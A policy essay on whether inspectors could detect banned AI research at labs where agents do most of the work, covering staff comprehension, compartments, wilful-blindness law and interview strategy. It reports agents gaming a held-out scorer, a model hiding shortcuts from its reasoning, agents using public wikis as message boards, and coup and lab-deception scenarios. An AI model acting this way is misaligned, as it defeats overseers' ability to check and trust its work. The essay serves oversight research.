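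Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the two may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able.

The quiz covered the library, whereas an inspector would ask about the project. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested students on their own projects. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited the code for them and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. They then answered questions, mostly without seeing their code, about which functions it contained and what particular pieces were for. The agent users had built better games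 but scored much lower on the questions. They also rated their own understanding lower, which is mildly encouraging for an inspector, since supervisors who know they don't understand something can say so.

People who work more closely with the AI understand more of the work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write short pieces of Java, with and without a chatbot, and then planted errors in the code. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They took about 42 seconds to find each error in the chatbot-assisted code, which was much closer to the time for their own code (about 33 seconds) than for unseen code (about 87 seconds).

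Staff at a lab that uses agents probably understand less than that result suggests. Each task in the experiment involved a single function, and participants had to fit the chatbot's output into the program themselves. On one of the three tasks, the chatbot reliably failed on its first attempt, so people had to get involved. An agent that works unsupervised for days doesn't need people to do any of this.

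Experience does not guarantee understanding either. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) reports on ten experienced developers who used an agent on an unfamiliar codebase. Performance and understanding matched for eight of them. One of the others passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. Ten people are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but the first of these two cases shows that an inspector can't infer from a project's success that the person in charge could describe it.

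AI assistance can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study and write an essay on an unfamiliar topic. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the students who used AI mainly had it explain things. The gains faded for the 9% who had it do the work for them. By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help made people do worse afterwards without it, mostly when they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

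These results are consistent with each other if delegating work to AI reduces understanding but AI use in itself does not. In most of the trials, though, people chose whether to delegate, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Balepur and colleagues came closest to assigning delegation at random, and they found a large loss of understanding. Their participants were students working on a game for under an hour, and their situation was very different from that of a senior researcher directing agents on a problem they have studied for years. Such a researcher might understand a new optimiser from a few lines of code, but only if they read the code.

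### Who reads the code

In most software companies, a second person reviews each code change before it is merged, so that person may also know what was done. AI has reduced this human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and each reviewer had twice as many to review as before. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

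The share of changes that a human reviewer commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at around half, and those reviewers may have read the code closely or hardly at all. The remaining changes, nearly a third, had neither a comment nor an approval from a human reviewer, so the person who prompted the AI may be the only one who looked at the code.

The company sells business software, and an AI lab may guard its training code more carefully. But He and colleagues also found that developers did not revert a larger share of changes afterwards. The revert rate is a coarse measure of quality that misses many defects. Still, a company that sees no harm from reducing review has little commercial reason to restore it.

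Some developers knowingly put off understanding their code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls this comprehension debt, which builds up when teams accept working code before they can explain it or safely modify it. "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward," one practitioner said. Habits vary among the experienced users of coding agents in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). One refuses to ship code they don't understand, and another no longer reads much code.

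It is becoming ordinary for staff at AI labs to know only the goal of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says of engineering at the company that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method." Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's account of bad days, and engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the code. But that employee might be unable to tell an inspector what their agents had been doing.

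Labs may also rely on scores instead of human judgement for safety reasons. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic described agents that each try to fix one known fault in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. A benchmark measures whether each fix works. The researchers consider this safer than automating research that people must judge, because people can misjudge the work and miss an agent's errors. But it also means that labs can accept a fix that nobody understands.

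### The same problem in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

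Whoever wrote those prompts knew the goal precisely, and knew the result once the model had finished. OpenAI's staff probably could not have worked through all 722 research papers before posting them. They did not need to in every case, because about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics. Such a check can justify complete confidence in a theorem that no human has understood. An inspector could learn from the staff that a problem had been solved, but might have to ask the model or an outside mathematician how.

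The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now require a video in which an author explains the work, because they say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They also limit each author to five submissions and publish a list of submissions with the authors' names. In November the list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received.

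The video rule, like an interview, relies on the idea that someone who understands a piece of work can explain it. An author could get round the rule by having an AI system teach them the proof before they record. This matters less to an inspector than to a conference, because a supervisor who learned the method afterwards can still describe it. A bigger problem is that authors choose to submit to STOC, whereas a lab that is hiding a project will not volunteer it for explanation.

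### When staff are wrong about their own systems

Someone can fully understand a method and still be mistaken about whether their lab has used it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google disclosed that it had used a method by accident. It meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but in one training run it also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, partly because it had stopped mentioning some of those it took. The share of shortcuts it took without saying so rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

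Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but it did so by mistake in a training run. If an agreement had banned the practice and an inspector had asked about it before Google noticed the mistake, the people who designed the run would have sincerely denied it. Nobody would have known, even though humans had set up the training and understood the technique. Such ignorance can be temporary, as Google eventually found the error and published it.

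The accident also shows how a supervisor could misjudge an agent, since anyone who had counted the model's shortcuts by reading its reasoning would have thought it took far fewer than it did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in December 2026 that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable for other reasons. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, it found that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

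A diligent supervisor could therefore read everything an agent wrote about its work and still have an incomplete understanding of the method without realising it. In an interview, they would sound the same as someone who understood it fully.

### Work that nobody ordered

An agent could also break an agreement while pursuing a permitted goal. Suppose a lab asks agents to cut the cost of running an existing model, which the agreement allows. The agents find that a slightly retrained model is cheaper to run, and while retraining it they devise a new optimiser. They have then broken the agreement without anyone deciding to, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

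No agreement restricting AI research is in force, so no agent can have broken one yet. But researchers have documented agents reaching a permitted goal by methods their supervisors had tried to block. The fullest account concerns the Anthropic experiment in which agents far outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They put the correct answers out of the agents' reach and scored the agents' predictions on a separate server.

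Some agents still worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. In a test on judging computer programs, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, bypassing both the weak model and the strong one. Wen and colleagues wrote, "None of the authors predicted these hacks." When they closed one route, the agents found others. If an agreement had banned any of these techniques, the people in charge could have truthfully said that they never asked the agents to use it.

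Agents working outside the laboratory have surprised their developers too. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. The statement followed an earlier Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Outsiders could see the messages because they were on public websites, but an experiment that nobody ordered, run on a lab's own chips, would leave nothing for the public to find.

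No one knows how often this would happen under an agreement. Agents scored on results have reason to try whatever works, and a new optimiser is an obvious thing to try when the goal is cheaper training. A lab could forbid it in the agents' instructions, but Wen's team had also tried to keep its agents within bounds.

The same experiment gives some reason to expect that people will at least know the general direction of the work. The agents made faster progress when the researchers gave each of them a different line of research. Without that, they crowded into a few similar ideas. But they did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. A lab that wants results therefore has an incentive to choose the directions and leave the methods to the agents. Its supervisors would then know more than the goal of the work but less than its result.

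### Logs, and knowing that something happened

One counterargument is that agents keep better records than people do. Human researchers tend to publish what worked and forget the rest. The agents in Wen's experiment recorded every failed idea and discarded setting by default, and the researchers stored the important logs where an agent could not delete them by accident. Scher suggests that automated tools could screen a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only signs of restricted work, which would protect trade secrets. An agent that left a new optimiser out of its written reasoning would still have to run the optimiser's code, which would appear in a log of the code.

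A supervisor can also use a log to learn what they don't know about the agents' work. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect understanding and checking to get harder if labs reward agents only for results, because the agents may then use methods that people struggle to follow. For now, a supervisor who knows only the result could often learn the method in an afternoon if they had a reason to look. An inspector's question might give them a reason, although a lab with something to hide would prefer that they not look.

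A supervisor who never learns their agents' method can still tell an inspector something worth investigating, such as "my agents used 500 chips for three weeks and training got 20% cheaper." More people could therefore expose a violation if inspectors ask about goals, chips, dates and unexplained gains than if they ask whether anyone has done restricted research.

Honest labs will produce the same answers. If agents write most of the code and reviewers approve half the changes without comment, many supervisors at a compliant lab will have results that they can't explain. Suppose 80% of them would admit to having such a result, compared with 90% at a lab that is breaking the agreement. The admission alone would raise an inspector's estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to only 11%, but it would identify a project whose logs the inspector could ask to see.

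## Whether a lab could keep its staff ignorant on purpose

Compartments keep honest staff ignorant as a side effect of guarding against spies, and AI agents do so as a side effect of saving labour. A lab that meant to break an agreement restricting AI research might keep its staff ignorant on purpose, so that they could answer inspectors truthfully without revealing the violation. No such agreement has ever been in force, so no lab has yet had inspectors to deceive. The argument that a lab could deceive them this way rests on incentives, on what AI agents can now do, and on how people in other organisations have avoided knowing things.

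### Why ignorant staff are safer than lying ones

A manager who keeps staff ignorant doesn't have to tell them what to hide, keep their stories consistent or worry that one of them will have second thoughts about lying.

A manager who wanted to keep staff ignorant would have a respectable reason to give, since compartments protect a lab's secrets from spies. A compartment for a banned project could have the same paperwork and the same explanation as any other. Staff outside it would notice little, because a colleague's refusal to explain a code name isn't suspicious in a lab where nobody may ask what code names stand for.

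AI agents remove the riskiest step, recruiting people. The remaining staff might be few enough for the manager to know each of them well.

The lab could also influence whom the inspectors interviewed. They would need help finding their way around an unfamiliar organisation, and the lab could introduce them to the leaders of its permitted training teams, who would be sincere, senior and well informed about everything except the banned project. If the lab chose ten of the twenty interviewees and the inspectors drew the other ten at random, the inspectors' chance of exposing a project known to 40 of the illustrative lab's 400 staff would fall from 45% to 26%.

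### How small the group could be

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the best-known argument that AI will let a few people do what once took many. They were worried about someone seizing control of a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or expose it. Once AI systems can do those people's jobs, they argue, a leader no longer needs their consent.

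Davidson and colleagues expect the same change inside AI companies, for two reasons. First, companies will restrict access to their most dangerous models, but a chief executive could demand an exemption from limits and monitoring, citing, for example, productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to object. Second, automation would then remove most researchers' reason to use the best models, which could leave only senior leaders with access. They argue that a small group could then develop increasingly advanced models without involving anyone else, and hide how capable those models were. In their fictional example, Dr. Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government project in 2030, gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

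The argument is stronger for restricted research than for coups, because developing a better optimiser takes agents and chips rather than the control of physical force that a coup requires.

It depends on AI systems that outperform the best human experts, which did not exist when Davidson and colleagues wrote. METR found in late 2026 that people were still central to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, but that may not last. Lermen (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of 2028, though Lermen cautions that such statements come from commercial labs.

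Davidson and colleagues themselves argue that AI systems won't be blindly loyal to a company's leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. Developers could train research systems to refuse certain requests, and could set up security that even senior executives cannot override. A leader who wanted a secret project would have to get these protections removed, probably with help from the staff who maintain them. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader might manage it.

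A second reply comes from a commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, who argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, since they can't easily use humans to control it, and so make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. A manager running a secret research project would have a milder version of this problem. With no colleagues to check the work, the manager could not easily tell a real improvement from a trick that raised the score, and agents in Anthropic's experiment found several such tricks. Bringing in a second expert would solve this, but then another person would know about the project.

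The law has also changed since the paper appeared. Davidson and colleagues wrote that companies had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal models developers must provide. A manager hiding a project would still have to keep it out of an official document that other people help to write.

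### What would get in the way

Agents would spare the lab much of the delay that compartments caused in wartime, but the lab would still need to use what they found. A company that breaks a ban to get ahead of its rivals gains nothing from a new optimiser until it uses it to train its products. Then either the training team learns about the optimiser or the products improve for no reason the team can explain.

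Outsiders could notice the improvement too. Scher suggests that independent testers evaluate models for unexplained gains, since an agreement that limited both compute and research should hold capabilities roughly steady. A surprising score would help inspectors decide where to look, but Scher does not think it could prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict well how a change in training affects what a model can do, and models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

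People also leave labs. If 15% of a lab's staff left each year, whatever they worked on, a secret project with twenty members would lose about three of them in the first year. Within two years, a project with four members would have a 73% chance of losing at least one, and a project known to a single manager would have a 28% chance of losing that manager. Former staff no longer depend on the lab for a salary, and *Article IX* of the MIRI draft would let inspectors interview those who used to work on restricted topics. Anyone who took part after the ban would still risk prosecution by admitting it, so leaving might do less to make them candid than it would for a bystander.

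The project would also spend money. Baker and colleagues propose financial audits to check that an organisation's cash flows add up, and simple checks of whether its claimed activities make sense, such as a major AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Forging the accounts is possible but harder when finance staff can report it. Hiding hardware can also create witnesses. A company that put a data centre underwater to escape satellites, for example, might have to hire one of the few firms that have built one before.

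These checks work on large projects but could miss small ones. Sixteen chips would hardly show up in the accounts of a company that spends billions on compute, and a series of small experiments might never reach the stage at which money, products or suppliers would reveal it.

The hardest obstacle to remove is that somebody has to organise the ignorance. A manager who wants to keep staff away from a project has to know roughly what they must not find out. The manager then has to ask a security officer for a compartment, perhaps without the usual review, or ask an administrator to give some agents their own chips and keep their logs separate. Even when almost nobody knows about the research, the officer or administrator knows that the manager made an unusual request.

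The manager could also try to know less by giving agents a broad goal, such as "make training cheaper", and never reading what they did. If the agents then committed a violation, nobody would have ordered it. Whether the manager's ignorance counts as deliberate depends on what the manager suspected.

### Chosen and unchosen ignorance

The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can be an asset because it helps people and institutions deny liability after a crisis. McGoey's main example is Ketek, an antibiotic made by Sanofi-Aventis that was linked to liver failure. McGoey found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers competed to show that they had known least about the drug's safety. In *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (University of Essex, 2019), an interview about a later book, McGoey said that people can stay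 ignorant by stopping inconvenient facts from coming to light or by not asking the right questions. A research manager who never opens the agents' logs would be doing the latter.

Organisations can produce the same result without anyone wanting it. Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *System Effects*, she uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure, and people's dependence on one another for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight. People throughout NASA knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in Challenger's boosters on earlier flights, and that foam had hit the shuttle. Nobody concealed either problem. But all four levels of NASA's pre-launch review relied on the engineers closest to the hardware, who had judged the flaws safe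 to fly, and each level passed that judgement upward.

NASA also had an external safety panel, which was independent but inspected infrequently. Staff told the panel about a problem only if engineers had already defined it as serious. Inspectors at an AI lab could easily end up in the same position, hearing only about experiments that researchers had themselves classified as restricted.

Vaughan's experience shows how easily an outsider can mistake this for a plot. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she chose Challenger because she was looking for an organisation that had broken rules, and the official report seemed to describe calculating managers who had ignored a known danger. When she read the underlying documents in the National Archives, she realised that a member of the investigating commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers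 used. The managers had consistently followed their agency's decision-making process. An inspector who arrives at a lab expecting a cover-up, and who doesn't know how its engineers talk, could make the same mistake and wrongly accuse its staff.

### The fryer and the lawyer

American judges have had to decide when ignorance is deliberate. In one of their best-known cases, a company kept its own lawyer uninformed. SEB, a French manufacturer, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech Appliances, wanted to make a fryer for an American brand, so it bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The one it bought had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

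Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's product. The lawyer searched, missed SEB's patent and cleared the product for sale. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known about the patent.

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge if a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha's president held several US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The law firm Finnegan notes that the justices gave much weight to Pentalpha's failure to tell its lawyer that it had copied SEB's product. They could see no motive for this except to be able to deny knowledge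 later.

Like an honestly ignorant employee, the lawyer would have given an inspector a sincere and expert opinion that nothing was wrong. The justices learned more by asking why the person whose job was to check had not been given the facts. At an AI lab, an inspector could ask the same about whoever reviews research for compliance. Ordinary researchers are ignorant of many things for good reasons, but a lab has no obvious security reason to hide a project from a reviewer it has already cleared.

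The lower court had found it enough that Pentalpha was indifferent to a known risk. The justices rejected that standard, partly because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing, according to the law firm White & Case. Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, welcomed the stricter test as a needed restraint on prosecutors. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, thought even this test went too far, because wilful blindness is not knowledge.

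Automation makes the requirement of active efforts harder to meet. Pentalpha had to withhold information from its lawyer, but a manager whose agents write the code, run the experiments and return a score can stay ignorant of the method without doing anything. That would look the same as careless supervision, which the court's test deliberately excludes.

### When the knowledge exists only in pieces

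Another legal theory deals with organisations in which no single person knows enough. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. So if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both.

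The appeal court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), reasoning that corporations compartmentalize knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so. The prosecution also had to prove that the violation was wilful, which knowledge alone did not establish. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, one way to prove this was to show the organisation's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties.

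Other courts have refused to establish an organisation's fault by combining the knowledge or conduct of employees who might each be blameless. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest while advising the US nuclear regulator. The judges objected that the jury could have found the company liable by combining innocent pieces of information held by different employees. The same year, the highest court in Massachusetts held that a nursing-home company could not be guilty of manslaughter on the combined conduct of several employees unless at least one of them was individually guilty.

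The disagreement matters for a lab that splits a restricted project into two compartments, each of which looks harmless on its own. The lab would count as knowing what it was doing under the bank ruling, but might not under the later ones. The bank ruling gives a lab less reason to split the project because it removes a legal advantage of doing so. Neither approach settles what happens when an AI agent holds the missing piece, because both concern what employees know.

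### Telling a careful lab from a cheating one

An inspector who finds strict compartments learns little about the lab's intent. Suppose 90% of cheating labs have them, and so do 60% of compliant labs, which also have secrets to protect. Finding them would raise the inspector's estimate that the lab is cheating from 10% to only 14%. The inspector would learn more from how the compartments came about and how the lab responds to requests to look inside them.

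| What an inspector could check | More typical of a careful lab | More typical of a lab hiding a project |
|---|---|---|
| When the compartment began | After a theft, a security review or a breakthrough | Around the time the ban took effect |
| Whom it keeps out | Outsiders first, with model weights guarded just as closely | Colleagues and the lab's own reviewers, with weaker defences against spies |
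| Access for inspectors | Entry under confidentiality rules | Refusal, or interviews only with people the lab picks |
| Accidental discoveries | Reports some of them | Reports none, though its agents run many experiments |

The last row draws on *Article IX*, which would require countries to set up secure channels for reporting inadvertent discoveries that count as restricted research. Agents that try whatever works will probably make some of these discoveries. A heavily automated lab that reported none for a year might be hiding them, or might never have looked for them.

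Timing can mislead in a similar way, because an agreement would bring in foreign inspectors and so give honest labs a good reason to tighten security the month it took effect. If 40% of cheating labs and 5% of compliant ones set up a new compartment that month, finding one would raise the probability that a lab is cheating from 10% to 47%. If 20% of compliant labs did so, the probability would rise to only 18%. A cheating lab could also avoid creating this evidence by using a compartment it already had.

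Access is probably the best of these clues because it is hard to fake. A lab can copy a careful lab's paperwork, but letting inspectors into every compartment exposes whatever is there. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming that a country that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. According to Scher, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member country, and the inspected country may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. A compliant lab might also refuse inspection to protect its secrets, so a refusal would be fair evidence only if the agreement had offered a way to inspect without revealing them.

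Scher thinks that making labs register research plans in advance would also leave them fewer excuses. If inspectors then found restricted research, either the authorities had wrongly approved it or the lab had evaded registration, which would be a flagrant violation in itself. Agents would add a third possibility, since they can stray from an approved plan into banned work without anyone asking them to.

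### With and without a government's help

A company acting alone risks being caught by its own government. If the country has signed the agreement, its police can search the offices, its tax authorities can examine the accounts, and its courts can protect an employee who talks. The company can dismiss people or sue them, but it cannot lawfully imprison them. Scher describes established AI companies as generally law-abiding, and a large one employs lawyers and accountants whose careers would be at risk. Such a company could probably keep most of its staff ignorant of a small project for a while, but it would struggle to hide a large one, or to hide any project for long.

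A government that wanted the work done could remove most of these obstacles. It could classify the project, vet the staff, make disclosure a crime and pay for the chips out of a secret budget. It could also provide the strictest compartmentalization, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may be unable to achieve alone. Computer security usually relies on trusting someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, and Baker and colleagues point out that a government could get all of these parties to collude.

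A government could move a few researchers and a copy of a known lab's best model to a site that inspectors have never heard of, so that it would not need to hide restricted research from the lab's remaining staff. Those staff would then say truthfully that their lab does no such research. Their most useful knowledge might be that several good people had left without saying where they were going. Other countries' intelligence services would have a better chance of finding the new site than interviewers would. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

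Government involvement also makes intent harder to judge, because a claim of national security can be both true and convenient. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into arms deals between BAE Systems, a British defence company, and Saudi Arabia. The government said that continuing would endanger Saudi cooperation against terrorism. McGoey argues that Tony Blair, then prime minister, pressed the attorney general to stop the inquiry because he wanted to avoid the embarrassment of having corruption exposed. She calls the power to halt such an inquiry a form of institutional strategic ignorance. In 2008 Britain's highest court ruled that the decision to stop had been lawful. If a government kept inspectors out of a compartment on security grounds, it could likewise be acting both to protect security and to avoid embarrassment.

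## Which staff answers keep their value

In early 2019 some Google employees suspected that the company was still working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that it said it had dropped. According to The Intercept (2019), they had been watching the project's code and budget. They counted about 500 code changes in December and more than 400 in January and February. About 100 workers were also still allocated to its cost centre, the account to which a company charges a project's expenses. The employees could notice all of this without understanding the code.

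Staff at an AI lab who cannot describe a closed project may still know that it exists, who left to join it, or which chips became unavailable when it began. Such facts can give an inspector a lead even when compartments or AI agents have left few people able to explain the research.

A lead can also be wrong. Futurism's *Censorship Lives* reported Google's reply that no work was happening on Dragonfly and that team members had moved to new projects. TechRadar's *Google may still be working on Project Dragonfly* reported that some people thought the code changes came from staff wrapping up. The monthly counts of code changes could fit either continued work or wrapping up. One source told The Intercept that they had ranged from about 150 to 500 since August 2017, so December was about as busy as the project had ever been, but January and February averaged little more than 200 each. A record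 of what the 100 workers were doing might have shown which explanation was right.

### Why more people hold a lead than hold the secret

At the illustrative lab, twenty random interviews have only a 6% chance of exposing the optimiser project that agents mostly run. Suppose thirty of the lab's other staff have each noticed an indirect sign of the project, such as a delayed job or a colleague who changed teams without explanation. If 80% of them would mention it when asked, because they see no harm in it, the same twenty interviews have about a 71% chance of revealing at least one such sign. Choosing interviewees by role would raise that chance.

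But jobs are delayed and people change teams at labs that keep the agreement too, so an inspector needs something to compare the fact with. Baker and colleagues suggest using the lab's own declaration to inspectors about its activities. An employee who is unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts it. In their low-tech version, the employee reads the relevant parts on a computer in a supervised room. The inspector's representative can't see the screen, which protects the lab's secrets, and the lab's representative can't see it either, so the lab doesn't learn what the employee is reading.

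If an inspector asks an engineer whether her lab does restricted research, she may only be able to say that she knows of none. But she may be able to contradict the lab's declaration if it makes specific claims, rather than using a phrase like "routine operations" that nobody can contradict. For example, if the declaration lists cluster B as serving customers throughout March, she may remember requesting it for customer work that month and not getting it.

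### Who would still know something

| Role | What they could say without understanding the research | How a lab could keep it from them |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who set goals | What they asked for, and which projects they discuss only in person | It could not easily do so, though they can keep their goals vague |
| People who allocate compute | Whose requests jumped the queue, and which teams lost chips | Book the chips under a permitted project |
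| Security staff | Which access lists have no stated purpose, and who asked for them | Run the project's access through a separate system |
| Finance staff | Which cost centres grew without explanation | Spread the spending over several budgets |
| Data-centre staff | When a cluster was busy, and which machines they may not touch | Use chips somewhere else |
| Supervisors of agents | The goals they set, and gains they cannot explain | Have the agents report to one manager |
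| Former employees | Who moved to which team, and what a project used to be called | Start the project after they leave |

Executives are unlikely to confess, but their answers still commit the lab to an account that other people can contradict. If the chief executive says nobody is working on training efficiency, but a finance officer has a budget line for it, an inspector can ask both to explain.

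The people who allocate compute are probably the best staff to question at a heavily automated lab, because chips given to one project are not available to another. Teams that lost chips to another project may remember it too. If software allocates the compute, someone still had to set its priorities.

Which other staff are worth interviewing depends on the violation. For undeclared work on a cluster that inspectors already know about, Baker and colleagues list the researchers, the officials who ordered the work and the staff who manage the cluster. For a hidden cluster, they add builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. But they had in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an experiment on sixteen chips might involve none of these extra people.

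A lab can also keep a project from the staff who are supposed to review it. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that Google kept its privacy and security teams out of Dragonfly, its search engine project for China, and that executives threatened to fire employees who spoke out. An inspector who had relied on those teams would have learned nothing about the search engine. But a reviewer who knows that a project skipped review can still tell an inspector which project to ask about.

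The lab might offer the inspector the wrong person, such as a junior colleague posing as the head of compute allocation. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing names with publications and social media, testing whether people know what their role requires, and checking whether the number of people in a role looks normal. They add that impostors could report the deception.

Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and they may fill the gaps with guesses. Colin McMillen, a former Google engineer, told The Intercept he thought the company would try Dragonfly again in a year or two under a different code name. That was an opinion about Google's intentions, much like the Iraqi generals' belief that the next unit had chemical weapons. An inspector would learn more by asking former employees what they saw before they left.

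### Three people who know of nothing

Suppose an inspector visits a lab that says it only runs and maintains existing models. Three employees truthfully say they know of no restricted research, and each mentions one odd fact.

| Who | What they report | Innocent explanation | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute scheduler | Someone reserved a cluster for five weeks under a project number with no description | The lab was testing new hardware for a customer | The log of jobs on that cluster |
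| Security administrator | In the same month she set up an access list for nine people, with no project name | The lab was negotiating to buy a company | The request for the list, and the reason given |
| Model tester | Afterwards the lab's main model did much better on coding tests, and nobody has said why | The testers gave an unchanged model better tools | The model's version history and the test settings |

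How much these facts should worry the inspector depends on how often they occur at compliant labs. As an illustration, suppose that at a lab with a secret project, whether banned or permitted (such as an unannounced product), the inspector has a 60% chance of finding the reserved cluster, an 80% chance of finding the unnamed list and a 50% chance of finding the unexplained gain. At a compliant lab with no secret project, the chances are 20%, 30% and 10%. Suppose also that 30% of compliant labs have a permitted secret project, and that the inspector initially sees a 10% chance that the lab has a banned one.

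Any one of the facts raises the suspicion to between 16% and 20%. If the inspector treats them as three independent clues and multiplies their effects, the suspicion reaches 46%. That is too high, because a permitted secret project could have caused all three. Allowing for this lowers the suspicion to 26%.

A suspicion of 26% is far from proof of a violation, but it justifies asking for three records, which might take a compliant lab a few days' work to produce. Suppose that the records would reveal a banned project, if there were one, 80% of the time, and would satisfy the inspector at 95% of compliant labs. The suspicion would then fall to 7% if the records were satisfactory and rise to 85% if they were not. Most of the evidence would come from the records, but the inspector would not have known which ones to request without the interviews.

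The inspector could also ask for records after hearing fewer than three facts. If the interviews brought out every such fact, requiring only one would lead to requests at 96% of violating labs and 64% of compliant ones. Requiring two would lead to requests at 70% of violating labs and 28% of compliant ones, which seems reasonable when a request imposes little burden. Requiring all three would limit requests to 8% of compliant labs but miss three-quarters of the violators.

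Many of the records probably exist already, though a legal duty to keep them would make a request harder to evade. Scher lists meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing jobs among the documents labs could be required to produce on request, and suggests comparing them with things inspectors can check themselves, such as product releases. Scher considers this easier to introduce than placing auditors inside a lab, but weaker as evidence.

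According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), AI companies constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. The commentary proposes that American and Chinese inspectors get read-only access to all these records, search them with AI agents, and question employees about their work.

Inspectors with that much access would depend less on interviews, but a lab's logs can be incomplete. If the employee who schedules compute remembers five weeks when nobody else could use a cluster, and the log shows the cluster idle, then either her memory is wrong or someone has removed the entries. Inspectors who searched only the remaining logs might never think to ask whether any were missing.

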